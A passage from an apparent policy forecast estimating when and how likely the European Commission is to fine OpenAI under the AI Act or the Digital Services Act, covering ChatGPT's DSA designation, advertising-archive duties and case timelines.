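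The forecast also depends on the wording of the opening announcement. If it includes a duty that officials can easily check, such as reporting an incident on time, findings could come three to six months before March 2028. If it concerns only the quality of a risk assessment, March 2028 looks more realistic. It also matters which models the announcement covers, since a case about a released model largely avoids the exemption.

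Preliminary findings would be the most informative event. At the pace of the three DSA fines, findings in March 2028 would suggest a fine between January and August 2029. Adding a month or two for a new legal question would be sensible. The findings would also show which reading of the exemption the Commission had chosen, though the company could still contest it.

A quiet year after an inquiry opens should change the forecast very little, since several DSA cases also had one. A formal decision to test a model would be clear evidence of delay, though it would also suggest that officials were serious about changing the company's safeguards.

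### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Commission can also act against OpenAI under the DSA, because it designated ChatGPT under that law on 31 August 2026. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to public security, elections, minors and users' wellbeing, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

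The Commission hasn't settled how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million EU users, but most people use the chat interface, which doesn't always search the web. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see an argument for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment.

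The DSA would be awkward to apply to the test incidents, because it concerns risks from the service that people use. A platform case about ChatGPT would more likely start with harmful answers, the protection of minors or advertising. An advertising case could be the fastest. OpenAI has announced that companies can advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will have to publish an archive of the advertisements. X received findings on its own advertising archive after only 207 days.

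The Commission could probably open a DSA case over ChatGPT in February 2027 at the earliest. It opened its case against Temu about a month after Temu's extra duties began, but it has usually waited much longer. A 20% chance of proceedings over ChatGPT by the end of 2027 seems reasonable, as does about a 5% chance of a fine by the end of 2029. Even if a case opened on 1 February 2027 and moved as quickly as Temu's, the fine would not come until late August 2028.

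A DSA case could also draw officials' attention away from the AI Act case. They might decide that pursuing a verifiable breach of platform law would be a safer way to get a first win against OpenAI than arguing over the research exemption. But they could also help the AI Office by using ChatGPT's risk assessment as evidence of what OpenAI knew about its models.

The second route matters most for how a forecaster words the question. The probability that the Commission will fine OpenAI under the AI Act by the end of 2029 is about 25%. If the question also counts a DSA fine, and the two fines are roughly independent, the probability rises to about 29%.
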